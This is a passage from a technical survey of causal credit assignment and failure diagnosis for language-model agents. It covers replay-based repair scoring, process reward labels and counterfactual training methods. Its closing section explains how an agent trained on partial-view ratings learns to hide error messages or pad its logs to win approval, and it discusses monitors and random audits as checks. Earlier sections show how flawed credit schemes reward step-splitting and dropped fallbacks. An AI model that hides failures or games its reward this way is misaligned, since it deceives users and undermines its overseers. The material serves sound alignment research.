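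Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a dataset that contains both injected errors and failures that arose naturally. A classifier that read one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 each found the labelled turn in 82 of 163 failures, but they succeeded on different kinds:

| | Injected errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

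Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since all the programming failures had injected errors. The mistake in an injected step may also be plain enough for a careful reader to spot without context, so a high score on such labels doesn't show that a model can trace how an error led to a failure.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its effect

Instead of comparing a diagnosis with a label, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test whether acting on it saves the run. A language model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The program replays the run with the new action. It also replays the agent's own action from the same point as a control, which the paper calls a paired placebo. The score is

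causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

Each success rate comes from five continuations. The control adds a comparison with plain retries, which CausalFlow lacked; there, a step scored 1 if any of three corrections worked. The program also removes or shortens any free text in the new action, so the model can't give the agent a plan, which the annotators could do in TrajAudit.

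The test uses 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online shop, averaging 66 steps per run. Canale and Soulis kept only tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three attempts, and runs that rarely recovered when restarted from a point before the agent's first irreversible action. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51.3 points. The agent succeeded in 55.8% of continuations after Grok 4.7's corrections, compared with about 4.5% in the controls. The other models scored between 32.3 and 48.4 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

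The control matters more at some steps than at others. When the program picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without a control, these successes would have looked like repairs.

Canale and Soulis also forced one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to act at the last step of every run, and its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Always choosing the last step is therefore a poor way to repair these runs, although it matches 67% to 96% of the labels in three sets of runs in SILENT-Bench. (Canale and Soulis attribute this range to existing datasets in general, but it comes from those three sets.) When models chose the last step freely, however, 90% of the continuations succeeded. In these runs, the agent had typically left out one action at the end, so the step where it gave up was a good place to intervene.

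ReplayRCA has no human labels, so Canale and Soulis instead used the step that most other models chose. Diagnoses that named this step had an average repair of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for those that named a different one. Agreement with other models is therefore some guide to where a correction will work, but far from a perfect one. GPT-6 Astra named the consensus step most often, in 87% of the runs, but ranked only eighth in repairs.

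Naming the right step isn't enough to fix a run if the new action is wrong. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and after each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Three models went back to step 34 to look up an order. Two of them chose the same order and got three successes out of five, while the third chose a different order and got one. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and got none, although the control at that step succeeded three times out of five. With so few continuations, some of these differences may be due to chance.

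### The best repair and the original mistake

Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A correction could make it read the policy at step 5 or issue the right amount at step 40. If the agent misapplies the policy half the time even after reading it, the correction at step 5 works half the time, while the one at step 40 nearly always works. Step 40 is the better place to intervene in this run, but the failure began at step 5, so an engineer who wants to prevent similar failures would probably start there.

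The best repair can even replace a step that did no harm, because the new action may fix the run by itself. Suppose an agent correctly looks up an order at step 20, and a model replaces this lookup with opening the policy. If the run then succeeds, it does so because of the new information, even though the lookup caused no problem. This is common in ReplayRCA, where 419 of the 792 valid diagnoses made the agent read something it had skipped. Their average repair was 41.1 points, not far below the 46.5 points for diagnoses that redid a faulty operation directly.

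To find out whether the old action did harm, we could replace it with something that neither helps nor hurts, such as rereading a page already in the log. If the run still fails, removing the action wasn't enough to prevent the failure. By this test, the order lookup in the example would count as harmless.

A failed repair doesn't rule out a step as a cause either. Five of the failures were not repaired by any of the 13 models. In the 13 runs where the final check found three or more kinds of error, the average repair was only 13.4 points. Such runs may contain several independent mistakes, and a test that allows only one replacement can't detect a joint cause.

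### First errors in mathematics

Mathematical solutions are easier to restart than agent runs because there is no database or website to restore. Researchers can therefore label steps automatically by having a language model complete the solution several times from each step. A step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. The first step from which every completion fails counts as the first error.

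Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared these labels with human labels and with the judgments of another language model. They trained a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, on each kind of label. In one test, the reward model had to find the first error in solutions that people had labelled. The score for this test, F1, combines accuracy on solutions with an error and on those without one. In the other test, the reward model had to pick the best of eight answers.

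| Source of training labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. Human labels do best when the task is to reproduce human labels, while labels based on completions do best when only the final answer counts. But the differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers gave 66.2%.

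Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that human labels record whether a step is correct, while completions estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. This chance is the expected return after the step. A correct step in a very hard problem can have a low expected return, and a wrong step can have a high one if the model usually fixes the mistake.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from a certain step. If it tries eight times, it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁸), so the step is labelled correct 57% of the time and wrong 43% of the time. These figures are the same whether the step contains a mistake that the model occasionally fixes or is sound but belongs to a problem the model rarely solves.

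*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of error when it compared automatic labels with existing human labels on 3,400 solutions, using four different models to complete the solutions. The automatic labels placed the first error too early mainly on problems that the model rarely solved. They placed it too late when the model could fix the first mistake but not the ones that followed. For the stronger mathematical model, these late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved. A better solver therefore reduces early labels but can make late ones more common.

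Ding and colleagues adjust for the model's ability by dividing its success rate from a step by its success rate from the beginning of the problem, capped at 1. If the model succeeds three times out of eight from both points, the step gets the full score of 1. The ratio serves a similar purpose to the control in ReplayRCA. They also treat the labels of steps just before an apparent error as uncertain. Together, these changes raised the F1 score for finding first errors from 19.9 to 59.1.

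*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also found that the labels depend heavily on the model that completes the solutions. Models that review and correct their work make wrong steps look better than they are.

Keeping only the cases where two methods give the same result can help, but it leaves out many cases. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the language-model judge and the completions gave the same location for the error, which was about 40% of them. A reward model trained on these found first errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

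However, human first-error labels don't necessarily identify a cause of failure. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists labelled solutions to physics problems and recorded the first false step "rather than the step most responsible for the final answer". Some solutions contained an error but still reached the right answer, so the labelled step could not have caused a wrong one.

### Which disagreements can more evidence settle?

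The run with the wrong population density shows how the different kinds of disagreement arise. At step 1 the agent opened the wrong town's page but soon noticed the mistake. At step 3 it copied the county's population instead of the town's, and at step 4 it failed to catch the error when it checked.

| Disagreement | Source | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator marks step 3 and another marks step 4 under the same instruction | Labels | A clearer instruction, or discussion of the evidence |
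| Correcting step 3 works in four of five replays, then in two of the next five | Chance in replay | More replays |
| The agent sometimes notices the wrong figure when restarted without a correction | Recovery in replay | A control at the same step |
| Supplying the right figure works, but telling the agent to reopen the page doesn't | Choice of correction | Several corrections, reported separately |
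| An annotator marks step 1 as the first mistake, but correcting it doesn't change the answer | Different questions | Saying which question the label answers |

Both findings in the last row are right, so more data can't remove the disagreement between them. The same is true of the physics solutions that reach the right answer despite a false step, and of omissions in SILENT-Bench, where a person could reasonably mark a mistake even though no action had made the goal unreachable.

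In mathematics, the disagreement has two sources. Completions measure the chance of success rather than correctness, and eight attempts give only an imprecise estimate of that chance. More completions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still depend on the model that produced them.

The TrajAudit result is encouraging for human labels on agent runs, but it covers only 30 selected failures. A stronger test would correct both marked and unmarked steps in the same runs, include runs with several mistakes, and use plain restarts as controls. If corrections worked just as well at the unmarked steps, the labels would be a poor guide to where the failure came from.

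## What happens when causal credit is used to train an agent?

A trainer adjusts the agent's policy over thousands of runs, so errors in the credit for individual steps do little damage if they cancel out.

### What a policy gradient needs from credit

A policy gradient makes actions more or less probable in proportion to their credit. The average update is right if, in any state s, the average credit for an action a is

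average credit = Q(s, a) − b(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after the action, and b(s) is a reference value that may depend on the state but not on the action. Take the agent that picks at random between two search engines, one with a 60% success rate and the other with 80%. On average, its shift towards the second engine is proportional to the difference between the two credits:

| What we compare each engine with | Credit, 60% engine | Credit, 80% engine | Difference |
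|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The agent's average (70%) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A tool that works 90% of the time | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| A 50% tool for the first engine, a 90% tool for the second | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Every comparison in the last row is accurate, but the agent learns to prefer the worse engine. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the comparison leaves the gradient unchanged on average if the alternative depends only on what came before the decision, but adds an error term if the alternative also depends on the action under review.

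Giving every step the whole return of the run also meets the condition, because the average return after an action is Q(s, a). Replacing the whole return with each step's advantage therefore changes only the speed of learning, though the gain can be large. If one option has a 55% chance of success and another has 45%, and each is credited with the whole return, we need about 200 runs of each from the same state before the difference is twice its standard error. A language-model agent may never reach the same state twice, which is why methods such as TWICE are designed to reduce noise.

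Finer credit changes what the agent learns when the average credit no longer fits the formula. Degrees of responsibility have this problem.

### Splitting a step

Suppose that whenever a run succeeds, we reward the agent for each step by that step's degree of responsibility. In the Redundant run, the calculation receives 1 and each lookup receives 1/2, for a total of 2. If the agent splits the calculation into n parts and needs all of them, each part is a but-for cause and receives 1. The total rises to n + 1, although the user gets the same answer.

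An agent that maximizes this total will choose long chains of necessary steps. Suppose it can do the calculation in one step, with a 90% chance of success, or in five, with a 60% chance. The expected totals are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so training favours the less reliable method. If the shares of credit added up to the return, the expected totals would be 0.9 and 0.6.

Training with the later formula for degrees of responsibility, which counts variables that we hold fixed, can also lead an agent to give up its fallbacks. In the Backup run, the formula gives the database lookup 1/2 and the calculation 1. Suppose the database works 95% of the time and the agent never makes a mistake in the calculation. With the encyclopedia as a fallback, the agent always succeeds. It earns 1.5 when the database works and 2 when it has to use the encyclopedia, an average of 1.525. Without the fallback,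 it succeeds only 95% of the time, but both steps are indispensable to each success and together earn 2, so the average is 1.9.

An obvious fix is to divide each degree by the sum of the degrees, so that the rewards in a successful run add up to 1. The best policy then stays the best, by return equivalence. But the trainer still has to decide which rewards count towards a step's credit. If every reward in the run counts, each step still gets the whole return, as it did before the split.

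Trainers usually count only the rewards from a step onwards, since an action can't affect rewards that came before it. Here it can, because we calculate the shares after the run has ended. Suppose the agent has found the population in the database and is deciding whether to check the encyclopedia as well:

| | Database lookup | Encyclopedia lookup | Calculation | Reward from the decision onwards |
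|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the encyclopedia | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Check it as well | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The second lookup doesn't change the chance of success, but it takes 1/4 of the credit from the first lookup. An agent trained this way will keep adding redundant lookups. Shapley credit has a related problem, because an earlier step can receive some of the credit that a later action creates.

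Fixing the boundaries between steps, for example by counting each call to the language model as one step, makes splitting harder to exploit but doesn't prevent it, since the agent still chooses how many calls to make. It is safer to use causal analysis to decide which steps matter, then set the size of their credit by differences in return. If a step such as the polite closing can't affect the outcome in any run, setting its credit to zero removes noise without changing the goal.

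### Should training reward a step that made no difference?

In the Backup run, the database supplied the answer, but the agent would have recovered without it. Suppose the agent can write a database query that works or one that fails, and if the query fails, the encyclopedia has the figure with probability r. The working query then raises the chance of success by 1 − r. This increase is 0.1 if r is 0.9. If r is 1, there is no increase, so the return gives no reason to prefer the working query. The 2004 formula gives the working query degree 1 in both cases, so a trainer can't use this degree to measure how much the query raises the chance of success.

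A credit of zero for the working query is right if the return includes everything the owner cares about. If opening the encyclopedia takes time or money, the owner can subtract a penalty from the return, and the working query then earns credit for avoiding it. If the owner worries that the encyclopedia may one day disappear, the trainer can switch it off in a fifth of the training runs. The working query then earns an average credit of 0.2, even if the encyclopedia is otherwise perfect. The Halpern-Pearl definitions also use the contingency that the encyclopedia is missing, but here the owner decides how often it happens.

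With zero credit, the agent can drift away from using the database. But if it also becomes less reliable at using the encyclopedia, r falls and the database query earns credit again.

### An agent that avoids causing harm

Causal credit is sometimes used to change an agent's goal. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) trains an agent to avoid being an actual cause of harm. The agent can camp at a safe spot, which earns 10 points, or at an easier but unsafe one, which earns 20 and starts a forest fire. A fire costs 100 points. A pyromaniac will eventually burn the forest down anyway, so the returns are −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping. An ordinary learning algorithm therefore learns to start the fire.

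The but-for test doesn't help, because the forest burns in either case. Herlau's program instead works as follows:

1. When there is a fire, find its actual causes with a version of the Halpern-Pearl definition.
2. For each cause, estimate how much sooner it happened because of the agent's actions, compared with the actions that would have delayed it most. This gives a blame factor between 0 and 1.
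3. Multiply the largest blame factor by −100 and use the result as the penalty.

Herlau trained 50 agents with each method. The agents trained with the causal penalty camped safely and averaged a return of −90.0 under the original scoring, compared with −80.0 for the ordinary agents. The blame factor was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Using the largest factor instead of the sum avoids the step-splitting problem, since dividing the campfire into several necessary acts wouldn't multiply the penalty.

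The experiment shows that a program can turn actual causation into a reward that an agent learns from. It doesn't show that the definition is needed. A fixed penalty of more than 10 points for unsafe camping would have produced the same behaviour, and Herlau didn't compare the two. The designer also supplied the program's causal model. For an agent that browses the web, writing that model would be most of the work.

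### Causes as a filter on experience

Too many things qualify as causes under the standard definitions when a world contains many objects. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, describe a robot that pushes a block from position 50 to 52, with an obstacle far behind it at position 20. The block would have stopped if the obstacle had been directly in front of it, so the obstacle's position is a but-for cause of the successful push. The same is true of the position of every other object that could have been in the way.

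Their definition of a functional actual cause removes most of these. It divides all possible situations into regions and identifies the variables that determine the outcome within each region. Wherever the obstacle is out of the way, the block's movement depends only on the robot, so the obstacle isn't a cause. Of the possible divisions, the definition uses the one that needs the fewest variables, summed over all situations. This produces a ranking of normal and abnormal situations that nobody has to write by hand.

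A program called JACI learns to do this from recorded data. One neural network chooses which variables to keep, and another predicts the outcome from those alone. In a simulated pushing task, JACI made errors in 13% of cases, compared with 22% to 41% for three other methods. The researchers judged the answers by which objects had interacted in the simulator and didn't use the results to train an agent.

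A follow-up paper, *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025), builds on a common method for learning from failure, which treats whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the goal. If a robot was supposed to push a block to one corner and pushed it to another, the run becomes a successful example of reaching the second corner. But if the robot never touches the block, the run becomes a successful example of leaving the block where it was. The robot learns very little about pushing from a training set full of such runs.

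The method keeps a relabelled run only if a chain of influence leads from the agent's actions to the target object. It tests each link by using a learned model to predict what would have happened without the first object. In simulated robot tasks, with five training attempts per method, agents trained with this filter matched or beat the alternatives and learned up to four times as fast. Detecting influence with the learned model worked about as well as using the true contacts between objects.

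This is the most direct evidence here that judgments close to actual causation can help an agent learn. The method uses these judgments only to choose which runs to learn from, so nobody has to convert a degree of causation into a reward. But the test for each link resembles the but-for test, so the filter could discard a useful run in which two robot arms push a block together and either could have moved it alone.

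### Forking runs during training

Several methods from 2026 go back to a point in a run, try a different action and use the difference in return as credit. They estimate what tends to happen after an action, so they test credit based on interventions rather than on the Halpern-Pearl definitions of actual causation.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, developed C3, a method for assigning credit to the messages that language-model agents in a team write to one another. C3 returns to the point where a message was written, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and runs the team to completion several times from each one. A message's credit is its average return minus the average return of the others. This credit is correct on average if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results and memory.

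The researchers call the credit exact, but they mean exact apart from sampling noise. For n alternatives with c continuations each, the noise in a message's credit has variance

σ² × n / (c(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the return after a given message. With four alternatives, four continuations each and an even chance of success, the standard deviation is 0.29. C3 will therefore often give the wrong sign to a message that raises the chance of success by 0.1.

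C3's ranking of alternative messages, based on four continuations each, had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 fresh continuations. A critic (a model that predicts the return) trained on the same data reached only 0.29. C3 became much less reliable for the first message in longer chains. When Chen and colleagues split its continuations into two halves and ranked the messages with each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 for a team of two agents and 0.01 for a team of ten. The choice of first message hardly affected the result in the longer chain, so there was little difference between messages to measure.

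*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (CRR; Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that repair software. CRR picks up to four steps in each run, favouring those where the agent was uncertain or changed a file. It tries one alternative at each and replaces the step's credit with the difference in return. The other steps keep GRPO's run-level credit.

CRR never compares an action with itself, so its reference value depends on the action, and the average credit can rank actions wrongly. Suppose an agent uses one tool 80% of the time and two others 10% each, with success rates of 60%, 65% and 30%. The second tool is the best, with an advantage of 0.075 compared with 0.025 for the first. But if CRR draws alternatives in proportion to how often the agent uses them, the first tool gets an average credit of 0.125 and the second only 0.083, because half of the first tool's comparisons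 are with the much weaker third tool. C3 avoids this by drawing its alternatives independently, so they can repeat the original action. CRR skips steps where the agent is almost certain what to do, which limits the distortion. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing steps after seeing the run gives some decisions more weight than others.

Meng and colleagues tried to save computing by replaying only some of an agent's decisions. A model first predicts the credit d for every decision. The program then replays each decision with a known probability q and, if it does, corrects the prediction:

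credit = d + (D − d) / q

D is the difference in return between the replayed action and its alternative. If the prediction is 0.1, q is 1/4 and the replay gives a difference of 1, the credit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. A credit of 3.7 is absurd as a description of the step, since the return can't exceed 1. But three times out of four there is no replay and the credit stays at 0.1, so the average credit is exactly 1.

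The table shows the main training results for the three methods. For the search questions, an answer counts only if the agent also identifies all the supporting evidence.

| Method and task | Control | Control's score | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, maths with two agents | Same credit for the whole run | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| CRR, software repair | GRPO with the same training time | 36.7% | 41.7% |
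| CRR, smaller budget | Same forks, used to select better runs | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Calibrated replay, HotpotQA search questions | Same access to replays, without the correction | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Calibrated replay, MuSiQue search questions | Same access to replays, without the correction | 33.0% | 36.8% |

Forking produces extra runs, and an agent might improve simply because some of them are better than the originals. The third row tests this by using the forks only to replace failed runs with successful ones. The agent improved less this way than when the forks were used to assign credit. CRR's advantage disappeared when restoring and replaying a run took four times as many resources, though that test had only one training attempt per setting.

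Increasing ordinary GRPO's training from 24,000 to about 37,800 runs raised its score only from 36.4% to 36.7%. So even if, in theory, finer credit changes only how fast an agent learns, it can determine how good the agent gets with a realistic amount of training.

More accurate credits don't always make better updates. Meng and colleagues compared replaying decisions at random with replaying mainly those where an error would affect the policy most. Random replay gave slightly more accurate credits on average (an error of 0.0649 against 0.0666), but targeted replay reduced the squared error in the gradient by 7%. In a separate test of one update from identical data, the correction had no clear benefit. It added 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, with confidence intervals that included zero. The gains in the table came from many updates.

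The methods also compare actions with different alternatives. C3 uses other messages from the same agent, CRR excludes the action taken from the alternatives, and calibrated replay draws alternatives from a separate fixed model. Zhang points out that different reference actions define different quantities, so we can't compare a credit of 0.2 from one method with 0.2 from another.

### Causes of approval and causes of success

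The return in these experiments came from a program that checked the answer. When the return comes from a person, credit assignment finds the causes of that person's approval, which may not be the causes of success.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an agent that installs software while the user sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the user gives 1 for a visible success, 0 for a visible error and 0.4 for a log that doesn't mention the installation, since the agent may simply have skipped it. Hiding errors raises the average rating from 0.5 to 0.7:

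| Effect of the step | On the rating | On whether the software works |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding error messages | +0.2 | 0 |

In a failed run, hiding the error is a but-for cause of a rating of 0.4 instead of 0. Every theory of actual causation discussed so far would correctly count it as a cause of the higher rating, and replay would find the same effect. Better credit assignment makes the problem worse, because it concentrates the reward on the step that misled the user instead of spreading it over the whole run.

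Lang and colleagues prove that this is a general risk. They assume that the rater sees a fixed part of each run, forms beliefs about the rest, and prefers the run that seems better. If training on such preferences produces a policy that is best by the ratings but not in fact, and no truly best policy also gets the best ratings, then the trained policy must do at least one of two things, compared with a truly best one:

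- Deceptive inflation: it makes the rater overestimate its results more, and so looks better.
- Overjustification: it makes the rater underestimate its results less, but at the expense of the results themselves.

An agent overjustifies when it fills the log with unwanted detail just to prove to a suspicious user that it did the work. Adding this detail also causes approval, and none of the detail is false.

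Knowing exactly what the rater saw and believed helps, but isn't always enough. In four small simulations with an artificial rater, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three. In the installation example, a successful run looks the same to the user whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no number of ratings can show how much the user would mind the hiding itself. Lang and colleagues cite other studies from 2024 as evidence that deceptive behaviour also emerges in practice when raters have limited information or time.

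A causal model can distinguish approval from success if it has a separate variable for each. We can then calculate each step's credit for approval and for success, and look for steps that raise the rating without improving the result. This requires someone to check whether the software works in at least some runs.

One way to find out whether the agent hid an error is to ask for the rating later, after the user has tried the software. The agent then gains no credit by hiding the error, and may lose credit if hiding it delayed the repair. Later ratings also reflect events that the agent couldn't influence, such as a faulty update the following week. These events add noise but don't bias training if they are unrelated to what the agent did. However, some harm may never reach the user, such as when the agent switches off a security setting but nobody exploits the weakness.

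Replay is hard to combine with human ratings of any kind because it needs so many. A 64-step run with four alternatives at each step and four continuations of each alternative would need 1,024 ratings. A reward model could supply them, but it would have been trained on the same raters' judgments and could miss the same problems they do. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in their training data, their method's score on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, about the same as the control's score with equally corrupted labels.

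Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, instead train a monitor to read complete runs and penalize the agent when a separate verifier confirms that it was deceptive.

Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap ratings based on a partial view with a smaller number of expensive, complete evaluations. The correction that Meng and colleagues use for replays would work here too. Suppose an auditor examines a random tenth of the runs and finds a hidden failure that the user had rated 0.4. The corrected rating is 0.4 + 10 × (0 − 0.4) = −3.6. Nine out of ten such failures keep their 0.4, so the average is 0, the correct rating for a failed installation. This works only if the auditor recognizes the failure and the agent can't tell which runs the auditor will examine.
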